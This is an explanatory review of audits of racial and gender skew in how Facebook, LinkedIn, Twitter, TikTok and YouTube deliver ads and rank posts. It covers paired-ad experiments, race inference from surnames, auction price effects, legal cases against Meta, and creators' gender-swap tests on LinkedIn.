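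People in different regions may have different tastes regardless of race, so the researchers built a second list with the regions reversed. Suppose the true racial gap between two ads is 6 points, but people near Raleigh are also more interested in one of them, which raises the measured gap to 9 points with the first list. With the reversed list, the same regional preference lowers the measured gap to 3 points, and averaging the two results gives the true gap of 6 points.

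The method has limitations. About 10% of the ads reached people outside the chosen regions, perhaps because they were traveling or had moved, and the researchers had to leave those people out. Only a few states publish voters' race, and the results cover only registered voters whom Facebook could match to an account.

Ads for lists of the year's best albums showed how strongly delivery could follow cultural stereotypes. The audience was 80% white for the country music list, 45% white for the general list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. The process that many people would call good service for music also distributes information about jobs and homes.

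Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five pictures. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% men and 72% white in the most extreme cases. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant after correction for the 55 comparisons. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, later replicated the findings with European audiences.

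The housing ads show why a comparison is necessary. Some of them reached audiences that were more than 72% Black, but a neutral ad for Google's home page, run at the same time and targeted at the same people, reached a similar audience. The high percentage alone is therefore not evidence of steering. The ad for cheap houses for sale differed from the neutral ad, with an audience that was only about 51% Black.

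### Jobs with equal qualifications

A platform could argue that it showed ads for lumber jobs to more men than women because more men were qualified. American law allows employers to prefer applicants with qualifications that a job truly requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ruled out this defense by pairing ads for jobs that required the same qualifications at companies whose workforces differed in gender makeup.

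One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix and for sales associates at a jeweler and a car dealer. The researchers ran each pair on both Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, repeated it with three audiences, and counted impressions. LinkedIn didn't report viewers' gender, so they uploaded lists of men from one half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half, then inferred gender from county.

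On Facebook, men received a larger share of the impressions for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad. The researchers concluded that differences in qualifications could not justify the skew on Facebook. They found no skew on LinkedIn.

The LinkedIn result doesn't prove that LinkedIn delivered the ads neutrally. Every ad received at least 340 impressions, and many received several thousand. With 340 impressions each, two ads could differ by about 7.5 percentage points by chance alone, so a real gap of 5 points could easily have gone undetected. With 3,000 each, chance could produce a difference of about 2.5 points.

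Men and women who are equally qualified for a job may not be equally interested in it. Women may have been more likely than men to click on the Instacart ad, so Facebook's predictions could have been accurate. The audit found that ad delivery followed the existing gender split between two similar jobs. It didn't measure whether the predictions were accurate, or whether a click was a good sign that someone would want the job.

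### Ads for colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same idea to race. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Studies have found that students at for-profit colleges default on more of their loans and earn less afterward than comparable students elsewhere, so it matters which kind of college people hear about.

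The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees, and most admitted the majority of applicants. In the first pair, 79% of students at Strayer University were Black, compared with 7% at Colorado State University. Each ad showed a campus or a logo and used the same wording apart from the college's name. Each pair of ads ran for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 per ad, to an audience of 15,000 Black voters from one region and 15,000 white voters from another. The researchers then ran the ads again with the regions swapped.

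In all six tests, Black users made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college's ad, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In one of the Strayer tests, the difference was 7 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than those between the lumberjack and cashier job ads, as one would expect from ads that looked nearly identical.

The researchers then repeated the tests with the colleges' own advertising. Most of the for-profit colleges' ads with people in them showed Black faces, and most of the public colleges' ads showed white ones, so the researchers chose a typical ad for each. The evidence of skew became stronger in every pair, and one of the Strayer tests now had a gap of 11 points. Chance could explain a rise from 7 points to 11 in a single pair, but is less likely to explain a rise in all three. Part of the larger gap comes from the colleges'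 choice of pictures, since Facebook's software responded to the differences between them.

A third set of ads was for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment or marketing. The DeVry ad's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the paired Colorado State ad. The private university's ad had a higher share of Black viewers in all three pairs, and the difference was significant in two.

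### Guessing race from names and addresses

Auditors who want to work outside the few states with suitable voter files have to infer people's race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

probability of a race, given surname and place ∝ share of that race among people with the surname × probability that a member of that race lives in that place

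Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a neighborhood, the odds that a resident with this surname is Black are 0.4 × 4 to 0.6 × 1, a probability of 73%. If a white person is instead four times as likely to live there, the probability is 14%. Auditors label people as Black if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, often 50%.

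The labels are often wrong. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. Of the people it labeled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labeled white, 14% were Black.

Errors like these hide skew in ad delivery. Suppose a platform shows one ad to 8% of eligible Black users and 12% of everyone else, and a neutral ad to 10% of both. With accurate lists of equal size, Black users make up 40% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the neutral ad's, a gap of 10 points. With BISG's error rates, half of the people on the "Black" list aren't Black, so about 10% of that list sees the first ad, compared with 11.4% of the "white" list. The first ad's audience then appears to be 46.7% Black, and the gap shrinks to 3.3 points. If each ad reached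 650 people, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points, so an auditor would detect the 10-point gap but not the 3.3-point one.

Imana and colleagues proved that, in their model, errors can only shrink a skew, not create one. They also showed how to correct for the errors when the error rates are known, although they tested the correction only in simulations. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% cut the share of white people on the "Black" list from 47% to 38%, but it leaves fewer people to advertise to.

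The proof assumes that the platform treats people according to their actual race, including those BISG has mislabeled. But BISG's errors aren't random. Black people whom it labels correctly tend to have more distinctive surnames or live in more segregated neighborhoods, and a delivery system that relies on behavior may distinguish them more easily. In that case the gap would be larger among them than among Black users in general, which would offset some of the shrinkage. Meta also uses BISG to measure race in the Variance Reduction System, which it built after a settlement with the US Justice Department.

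### When women cost more to reach

Ads can also reach fewer women because of prices. In a 2019 study, the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology that was intended to be gender-neutral. More men than women saw it, even though women who saw it were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers were competing harder for them.

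The auction formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the science ad is worth 3.0 cents in men's auctions, where the best competing ads are spread evenly between 2 and 4 cents. The science ad wins half of these auctions. Women are more likely to click on it, so it is worth 3.3 cents in their auctions, but the best competing ads there are spread evenly between 2.4 and 4.4 cents. The science ad wins only 45% of women's auctions, so women see it less often even though the platform correctly predicts that they are more interested.

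Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad to the same eligible audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people reached fell from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest, which fits that explanation well.

A recent study of Google search ads shows how hard it is to separate the two causes without a paired test. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examined a state agency's ads for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, and it ran two campaigns with the same settings, except that one maximized clicks on the ad and the other maximized further clicks on the website. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second, excluding users whose gender Google hadn't inferred.

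Men were more likely to click on the ads in the first campaign, while women in the second campaign were slightly more likely to go on to use the website. This suggests that the choice of what to maximize affected who saw the ads. But when the researchers later bought separate campaigns for men and women, the ads shown to women also cost more per impression. Corpus and Koenecke say they can't isolate the cause of the skew, because outsiders can't see how Google's real-time bidding works.

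Running two ads at once mostly rules out price as the explanation for a skewed audience. If it costs more to show ads to women, it does so for both the lumber ad and the cashier ad, so price can't make one audience 90% men and the other 85% women. Lambrecht and Tucker ran no second ad for comparison, so they could not separate the effects of prices and predictions this way.

The paired-audit researchers go further and say that market effects can't explain any of the gap. This is strictly true only if the two ads are about equally competitive overall. For example, at the same prices as before, a weak ad worth 2.6 cents for every user would win 30% of men's auctions and 10% of women's, so its audience would be 75% men. A strong ad worth 3.6 cents for every user would win 80% and 60%, so its audience would be 57% men. The 18-point difference would come entirely from prices, with no gender difference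 in predicted clicks.

Real differences are probably smaller, because Facebook adjusts its bids to spend each ad's budget, which partly offsets a weak ad's disadvantage. In the budget test, raising the daily limit fiftyfold moved the share of men by a little over 10 points. Price effects therefore can't explain the largest gaps that Ali and colleagues found. They could matter for a 7-point gap between two colleges if white users cost more to reach and the for-profit college's ad was weaker. Auditors could check by running each pair at several budgets or by choosing ads with similar overall click rates.

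### What carries over to unpaid posts

The tests with invisible pictures show that Facebook's software could predict from an item's content which gender would respond to it, even when the item had no history. Ads and ordinary posts depend on similar predictions, so a feed's ranking model could do the same with a friend's holiday photos.

The audits vary the content of an ad and measure the race or gender of the people who see it, so they do not test for own-group bias in a feed. To do that, a researcher would have to vary the author's group and compare the same post's reach among viewers from each group. The college ads with Black and white faces come closest, but those ads also came from different colleges.

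Ad delivery and feed ranking also have different goals. Most of these audits asked Facebook to find people who would click on a link or take a similar step, whereas a feed combines predictions of many actions, some of them negative. Nobody bids for places in the unpaid feed, so price competition can't affect it directly. A feed also has a long record of how each user has responded to particular friends, which may matter more than a post's content. A brief $50 campaign from an unfamiliar advertiser provides much less data, so the ad system may rely more on group patterns. The size of a gap in ad delivery is therefore a poor guide to the size of any gap in a feed.

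### Whether learned delivery is discrimination

The civil rights laws at issue distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Paired audits mainly provide evidence of disparate impact, because they show that outcomes differ by race or gender. Evidence of intent usually has to come from inside a company.

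Responsibility is also unclear when an advertiser asks for clicks and the platform decides how to get them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for content that others supply. Facebook has argued in court that advertisers alone decide who sees their ads and where. Ali and colleagues argue that their results contradict this, and that Facebook's role in choosing the audience might weaken its protection.

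The education audit became the basis of a lawsuit. On 11 February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. It alleged that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. On 24 July the court fully denied Meta's motion to dismiss, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, a notice from the Washington Lawyers' Committee, one of the groups representing the Center.

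According to Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, the court held that the allegations, if proven, would amount to both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the District's Human Rights Act. The plaintiff argues that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations, businesses that must serve everyone without discrimination, and that useful ads are part of the service. The court also accepted that Meta could have deceived consumers if it told them their ads were chosen for their individual traits when it was relying on group stereotypes. When Brody wrote in November 2025, the case was still pending and the court had not decided whether Meta did any of this. The plaintiff wants the court to stop Meta from steering education ads, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising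 practices*.

Brody reports that Meta says it gives people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale. Brody responds with two Supreme Court cases about segregated trains. In one, *Henderson v. United States* (1950), the railroad argued that few Black passengers wanted seats in the dining car. The court ruled that low average demand did not justify refusing service to an individual passenger.

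The analogy is imperfect because the railroad openly sorted passengers by race, while Meta's software predicts each user's behavior from many signals. It fits best when the software has little information about a person and relies on what similar people have done. A Black user who has never shown interest in for-profit colleges might then see ads for them because other Black users clicked on such ads. The claim that an ad is relevant is stronger when the prediction is based on the user's own history, though a click is still weak evidence that a college would serve someone well.

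The campaign group Global Witness ran test ads on Facebook and complained, together with women's rights organizations, that the audiences followed gender stereotypes. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and called the system indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Indirect discrimination doesn't require proof that Meta intended the result. Neither decision is legally binding.

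## Observational studies of who gets shown

Researchers can run paired tests on advertisements because anyone can buy two of them. For ordinary posts, they usually have to record what a platform shows and compare groups of authors without changing anything. These observational studies can cover millions of real posts, but the authors may differ in many ways besides their group. The results depend heavily on how each study measures exposure.

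### Twitter's audit of its own feed

Twitter itself produced the first large study of race and exposure on its platform. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) covered tens of millions of American users who posted at least once between 1 and 9 September 2021. Because Twitter didn't record users' race, the researchers assigned each user to the county where they had logged in most often during two weeks in August, and took each county's racial makeup from census data. They matched users to 3,099 counties.

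An impression counted if at least half of a post was on screen for half a second in the ranked feed, and repeat showings to the same reader counted once. The researchers then adjusted for how much each user posted and how many followers they had:

normalized impressions = impressions ÷ ((1 + posts) × (1 + followers))

The researchers called users "amplified" if their normalized impressions were above the national median. They used a regression to test whether the share of amplified users in a county varied with the share of Black or white residents. They ran it once with counties weighted by their number of Twitter users and once with all counties weighted equally.

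| Share of residents | Weighting | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | By Twitter users | 0.052 | 0.032 to 0.073 | 0.8% |
| Black | Equal | 0.059 | 0.036 to 0.083 | 0.8% |
| White | By Twitter users | −0.145 | −0.161 to −0.129 | 9.5% |
| White | Equal | −0.066 | −0.086 to −0.046 | 1.3% |

In the weighted results, the share of users who were amplified was about 0.5 percentage points higher in counties where the Black share of the population was 10 points higher, and about 1.5 points lower where the white share was 10 points higher. Neither result suggests that Twitter was showing Black authors' posts less.

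Belli and colleagues write in their introduction that the size of a county's Black population is not significantly associated with impressions. Their regression table contradicts this, because both confidence intervals exclude zero and the weighted coefficient is about five standard errors from zero. With 3,099 counties, even a very weak association can be statistically significant. The Black share accounts for less than 1% of the variation between counties in how many of a county's users were amplified. The white share accounts for more, but less than 10%.

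The researchers also split the counties in half by each group's share and measured the distance between the two halves' distributions of amplified users, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.17 for the Black share and 0.19 for the white share. With values this close, there is little reason to call one share related to amplification and the other unrelated.

### What the county figures can hide

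A pattern across counties may not hold for the people in them. Suppose Black users make up 10% of users in one county and 40% in another, and 40% of Black users are amplified in both. If 50% of other users are amplified in the first county and 60% in the second, the overall shares are 49% and 52%. The county with more Black users has the higher overall share, although Black users are amplified less often than other users in both counties.

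Pooling data can hide disparities. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of one vendor's hiring software. In that study, 26% of Black applicants had applied for positions where the system disadvantaged their group, but the researchers found no such disadvantage when they pooled the vendor's recommendations for all positions.

Belli and colleagues did not control for whether a county was urban or rural. Cities may have more events that people post about, and their populations tend to be less white. The coefficient for the white share more than doubles when counties with more Twitter users get more weight, so large counties probably account for much of the pattern. The researchers published their county data, so others can add this control. They also lost 120 counties because they could not match any users to them, and 90 of those were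 in the half with larger Black shares.

Dividing impressions by followers hides any disparity that arises because lower ranking slows follower growth. Suppose two authors each publish nine posts, and each post gets as many impressions as its author has followers. One author has 1,000 followers. The other would also have 1,000, but she has only 500 because her posts were ranked lower for years. She gets half as many impressions, but both authors score about 0.9.

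The formula also gives higher scores to people who post often. If two users have the same number of followers and average 100 impressions per post, the one who posts ten times scores about 1.8 times as high as the one who posts once. This happens because the formula adds 1 to the number of posts, which doubles the divisor for the user with one post but raises it only 10% for the user with ten. A county could therefore have more amplified users because its residents post more.

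An own-group bias might not show up in these totals even if the researchers had known every author's race. If Black viewers' feeds favored Black authors and white viewers' feeds favored white authors, the two effects would partly cancel when the impressions were added up.

### A control group without ranking

Twitter had a way to isolate the effect of ranking. When it introduced the ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. Their measure was the amplification ratio:

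amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

An amplification of 100% means that posts reached twice as large a share of users in the ranked feed as in the other feed. The authors and their posts are the same in both feeds, so the researchers didn't have to find comparable authors.

"Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter" studied posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, Twitter's ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. But a comparison of individual politicians found no significant relationship between party and amplification.

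Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people in the chronological feed, with no overlap, and 150 in the ranked feed, so each has an amplification of 50%. If the ranked feed shows them to separate audiences, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300. If it shows both to the same 150 people, the party's reach falls to 150. Anyone studying race would likewise have to decide whether to compare typical authors or the combined reach of each group.

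Twitter could have used its control group, which saw a chronological feed, to test whether ranking widened a racial gap in reach. For example, if ranking increased white authors' reach by 50% and Black authors' by 20%, the ratio of Black to white authors' reach would be 20% lower than in the chronological feed. Even without data on authors' race, Twitter could have calculated amplification for each county. The county audit counted impressions only in the ranked feed, so it didn't compare the two feeds.

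Even a gap measured this way would need careful interpretation. A chronological feed favors people who post often, regardless of which posts viewers value. Differences in follower numbers caused by earlier rankings would affect both feeds. Users in the control group also saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds, and Huszár and colleagues expect this made the measured effects too small. Twitter's ranking combined predicted engagement with other rules, so a gap alone would not show that engagement predictions caused it.

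### Two feeds from the same person

Researchers outside a platform can make a similar comparison by collecting each participant's chronological and ranked feeds at the same time. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analyzed data that another team had gathered this way from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than other accounts. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to or shared its posts. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's own account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones.

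In a study of race, such adjustments could remove part of the disparity itself, for example if prominent users are less likely to share Black authors' posts. The data used by Efstratiou and colleagues include the participants' race and gender, so a researcher who added the same information about the posts' authors could test for own-group bias.

View counts, which Twitter introduced in 2022, provide another measure. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) adjusted them for the popularity of the accounts that posted, using two large collections of political posts. In the collection about the war in Ukraine, the median adjusted view count for posts with links to other sites was about an eighth of that for posts without links. In the collection about the 2024 US election, it was about a quarter. The researchers found no systematic penalty on particular communities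 and did not examine race or gender.

A penalty on links could produce a group disparity even if the platform applied it equally to every linked post. Suppose posts with links get a quarter as many views as posts without them, and one group includes links in 30% of its posts while another includes them in 10%. The first group would average 16% fewer views per post.

### LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters

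*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025; published at the AAAI conference in 2026) audited the tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. The tool's score combines an estimate of how well a candidate fits the search with an estimate of how likely the candidate is to respond. The second estimate resembles an engagement prediction.

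Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran 78 different searches from New York and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty of the searches were plain job titles, such as "civil engineer", and 38 were detailed searches based on real job postings. They repeated many of the searches on five consecutive days. They inferred gender from first names, and these labels matched their own judgments 95% of the time. Race was much harder to infer from names. Even with only two categories, non-Hispanic white and everyone else, the software agreed with the researchers 72% of the time.

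The audit compared each group's share of the top places with its share of everyone the search returned. One of its measures expresses the difference as a logarithm:

skew = ln(group's share of the top places ÷ group's share of the pool)

If women make up 40% of the pool but 30% of the first 100 candidates, their skew is −0.29. MinSkew is the lower of the two groups' skews.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), a paper by LinkedIn researchers, had described a way to keep these shares balanced, and LinkedIn built it into its recruiter search. The company reported an average MinSkew of −0.011 for the first 100 candidates, close to the 0 that indicates perfect balance. Behzad and colleagues found −0.213 for the first 100 and −0.360 for the first 25.

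Those figures show that the lists were less balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but they overstate the disadvantage to women. MinSkew always measures whichever group is underrepresented, so even a random order produces a negative average. In a large pool that is 40% women, the average for the first 25 places would be about −0.19. The table gives a fairer test by comparing women and men separately with a random order. It shows how far each group's share of the top places fell below its share of the pool, in percentage points.

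| Ranking | Women, first 25 | Men, first 25 | Women, first 100 | Men, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Detailed searches | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Random order | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Both groups fell short on average, probably because some candidates had hidden profiles or names the researchers couldn't classify. In the first 25 places, women's shortfall was more than three points larger than men's in both kinds of search, while a random order left women slightly better off. The results varied widely between searches, with standard deviations of eight or nine points, so the size of the average gap is uncertain.

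The researchers conclude that the gender gap largely disappears by about the 100th place. Their averages support this for job titles, but for the detailed searches, women's shortfall was slightly larger in the first 100 places than in the first 25.

Women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 over the following days. The researchers couldn't tell whether people dropped out because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reordered the list. They found no consistent pattern by race, but with such unreliable labels they could easily have missed one.

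Under-representation alone doesn't show that engagement is the cause. LinkedIn's model may have predicted that women were less likely to respond to recruiters, but it may instead have rated their qualifications lower or found fewer of the search terms in their profiles. The auditors could see only the order of candidates, not the separate estimates behind it.

LinkedIn's correction makes the cause of the shortfall harder to find. If the company applied it exactly as described, a pool that was 40% women would put ten women in the first 25 places, whatever the model had learned. LinkedIn could have changed the correction since then, or its records of gender could differ from the auditors' guesses. The auditors also used a cheaper version of the tool that hides people outside the user's extended network, so their pool may have differed from LinkedIn's. LinkedIn's feed, the subject of separate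 disputes, would need its own audit.

### Recent studies of video platforms

Eizmendi-Iraola, Peña-Fernández and Morales-i-Gras (2025), in *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube*, compared popular science accounts run by five women and five men on each platform. The men received 96.9% of the views on YouTube, while the women received 56.6% on TikTok. Twenty accounts are too few to characterize either platform. The researchers also chose the accounts partly by follower count, and on YouTube the men had a total of 69.1 million subscribers while the women had 4 million.

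The men's YouTube videos averaged between 0.25 and 0.39 views per subscriber, a measure similar to the per-follower one in Twitter's audit. Two of the women averaged 0.29 and 0.30, within the men's range, while the other three averaged between 0.06 and 0.11. Much of the gap in total views therefore reflects the gap in subscribers, and the study can't show whether recommendations helped create the subscriber gap.

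Other recent studies vary the viewer instead of the creator. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, had 80 automated accounts watch mostly videos about cars, sports and gaming, and another 80 watch mostly how-to, style and personal videos. All 160 also watched some news and politics. Over 150 rounds of recommendations, YouTube showed the two groups political videos that differed in topic, ideology and the people featured. The researchers call the accounts male-coded and female-coded, but YouTube may have responded to their interests without inferring anyone's gender.

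*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) examined unsafe content shown to children and teenagers by analyzing videos that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok recommended to 396 test profiles, which varied in apparent race, gender and age. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) drew on interviews with Latino TikTok users. Three Afro-Latino participants said they had to search for Afro-Latino content because TikTok seldom recommended it. Neither study measured how widely a platform showed the work of creators of different races.

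### Access to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to better evidence and is meant to help them study algorithmic bias, among other risks. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), the rules on public data have applied since 2023, but the EU adopted the procedure for requesting non-public data only in July 2025, and the portal for requests opened that October.

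Much of the published work so far concerns the difficulty of getting data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organizational barriers. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes researchers' reports of unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. It also cites studies that found public posts and accounts missing from the data TikTok supplies to researchers. If the missing accounts came disproportionately from one group, a comparison of reach could overstate or understate the disparity. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reported in March that X gives researchers free access only in cases specified by the Digital Services Act and otherwise charges for data.

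Complete public data would still not be enough to test for own-group bias. View counts don't show who saw a post, or which posts the platform could have shown a viewer but left out. Platforms hold such records, and researchers could in principle get them through the procedure for non-public data. But researchers have to show that a request is necessary and proportionate, and *Puppets or partners?* warns that they may not know enough about a platform's data to specify what they need. Requests must also concern risks in the EU, so a study of race in American feeds may not qualify.

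Auditors would need more than access to records to run controlled tests. Behzad and colleagues wanted to create artificial LinkedIn profiles, but the company's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult, and the profiles raised ethical concerns. They have asked LinkedIn to provide test profiles that appear only in researchers' searches. Auditors could then compare the ranks of two profiles that were identical except for the name.

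## Creators' reports and tests run by users themselves

Creators can see how many views their posts get, but not how many the same posts would have got if someone else had published them. Some have tried to find out by changing their profiles or by publishing the same text as other people and comparing the results.

### Suggested accounts on TikTok

In 2020, Black creators complained that TikTok was giving their videos little reach. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) later studied how such creators respond. For BuzzFeed News' *The "Bubble Effect" Means You May Not See That Much Protest Content*, a reporter in Toronto opened a new account during the Black Lives Matter protests and looked for Black creators and protest videos to follow and like. This took some time because the main feed rarely showed them, even though the app's Discover page put Black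 Lives Matter first. But the reporter couldn't tell how many such videos were available on TikTok.

Marc Faddoul, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at the accounts TikTok suggests when a user follows someone. The suggested people resembled the person he had just followed, down to ethnicity and hair color, and he got similar results with a new account. According to the Daily Dot, he wrote on Twitter that TikTok would "only recommend people who look almost the same". He called his findings anecdotal. BuzzFeed News repeated the test and found that following a woman who wore a hijab brought up other women in hijabs, and following a Black woman brought up other Black women.

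TikTok replied that it could not replicate the results and that its suggestions came from collaborative filtering, which recommends accounts that people tend to follow together. That explanation addresses Faddoul's first suspicion, that the software was analyzing profile photos, but it does not rule out racial sorting, because people who follow one Black creator may mostly follow other Black creators.

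Sorting of this kind can preserve a gap in reach without widening it. Suppose Black creators make up 20% of all creators but receive 10% of follows. If every suggestion matches the race of the person just followed, Black creators will also receive 10% of suggestions, so the gap persists, as it does under the count rule. Faddoul warned that if the most popular creators are white, such suggestions make it harder for others to gain followers.

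His test didn't measure reach or separate race from subject matter. Someone who follows a woman in a hijab may want more videos about modest fashion. A better test would follow pairs of creators who differed in race but matched in subject, location and audience size.

*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) compared pairs of automated accounts in which only one account followed creators, and found that following also changed what TikTok recommended in the main feed. In one pair, the account that followed creators did not follow three of the four creators it was shown most often. The study didn't examine race.

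### The same post from four people

In June 2025, the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans and two men, Matt Lawton and Stephen McGinnis, published identical posts on LinkedIn at the same time. *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, a petition Evans started that November, gives each post's reach as a percentage of the author's followers. The figures were 0.6% for Gallop, 8% for Evans, 143% for Lawton and 51% for McGinnis. Reach can exceed 100% because LinkedIn also shows posts to people who don't follow the author.

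These percentages make the gap look much larger than it was in numbers of people. Rosseinsky's *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* puts the women's combined following at more than 154,000 and the men's at about 9,400. Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* reports that Gallop had more than 140,000 followers and that her post reached about 800 people. That leaves Evans with roughly 14,000 followers, so her 8% comes to about 1,100 people. The men's posts must have reached at least 51% of their combined following, or about 4,800 people. The men therefore reached at least two and a half times as many people as the women, whereas Lawton's percentage was more than 200 times Gallop's. Gallop had been on LinkedIn for 20 years, so many of her followers probably no longer use the site.

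Even if gender had no effect and the four accounts were otherwise alike, both women would finish below both men one time in six. Repeating the test with the same people would give a more precise comparison of those four accounts, but not of men and women in general. Evans also writes that the group designed the test to find out who could use certain words, not to study gender. The post therefore included terms that, by her account, the Trump administration had banned from a government website, and others such as "feminist".

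*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares identical posts on a larger scale, across 250 feeds on Bluesky, a social network where users can build their own feeds. The posts in each comparison had the same text but different authors, were written within two hours of each other, and were eligible for the same feed at the same time. The researchers tested whether differences in exposure were associated with each author's earlier exposure in that feed. With data on authors' gender, the same method could address Gallop and Evans's question across many accounts.

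### Women who listed themselves as men

By November 2025, many women on LinkedIn were changing their listed gender to male. Some changed nothing else, while others also changed their names, pronouns, photos or writing style. The table includes results collected by Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn*, and in TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*.

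| User | What changed | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and wording of posts | Views up 399% | Rosseinsky |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled | Rosseinsky |
| Rachel Maron | Gender setting and pronouns | Impressions on reposted material rose from under 150 to 30,717 | Telford |
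| Frank Dias | Gender, from male to female | Engagement fell | TechFinitive |
| Cass Cooper | Gender and apparent race | Reach fell | Telford |

The change in visibility had commercial value for some users. New weekly subscriptions to Taylor's newsletter through LinkedIn rose by 86% during her week as a man, according to an AFP report carried by Mathrubhumi.

Cooper, who is Black, doubted that the white women's results would apply to her. In Telford's account, her reach fell sharply when she presented herself as a white man and fell further when she presented herself as a Black man. The other reports describe only a switch to male, which Cooper said led LinkedIn to treat her as a Black man. She attributed the drop to how society and platforms treat Black men. That doesn't explain why her reach also fell when she presented herself as a white man, but she kept that profile for as little as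 a day, so much of that fall could be due to chance.

Telford also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments on LinkedIn and found that some users of both sexes had seen no meaningful change.

### LinkedIn's reply

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, responded in a blog post on 20 November 2025 that the company does not use age, race or gender as a signal when it decides which posts to show. According to Social Media Today, she also wrote that LinkedIn staff had tested some of the users' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced distribution.

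The statement that gender isn't a signal does not rule out proxy features. Jain listed position, industry and network among the signals LinkedIn does use, and these can all differ between men and women. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, describes a newer model that matches posts to members by topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education. ByteByteGo (2026) reports that LinkedIn trains the system that finds candidate posts partly on posts members saw but did not engage with. Members' own bias could therefore also enter through the training data.

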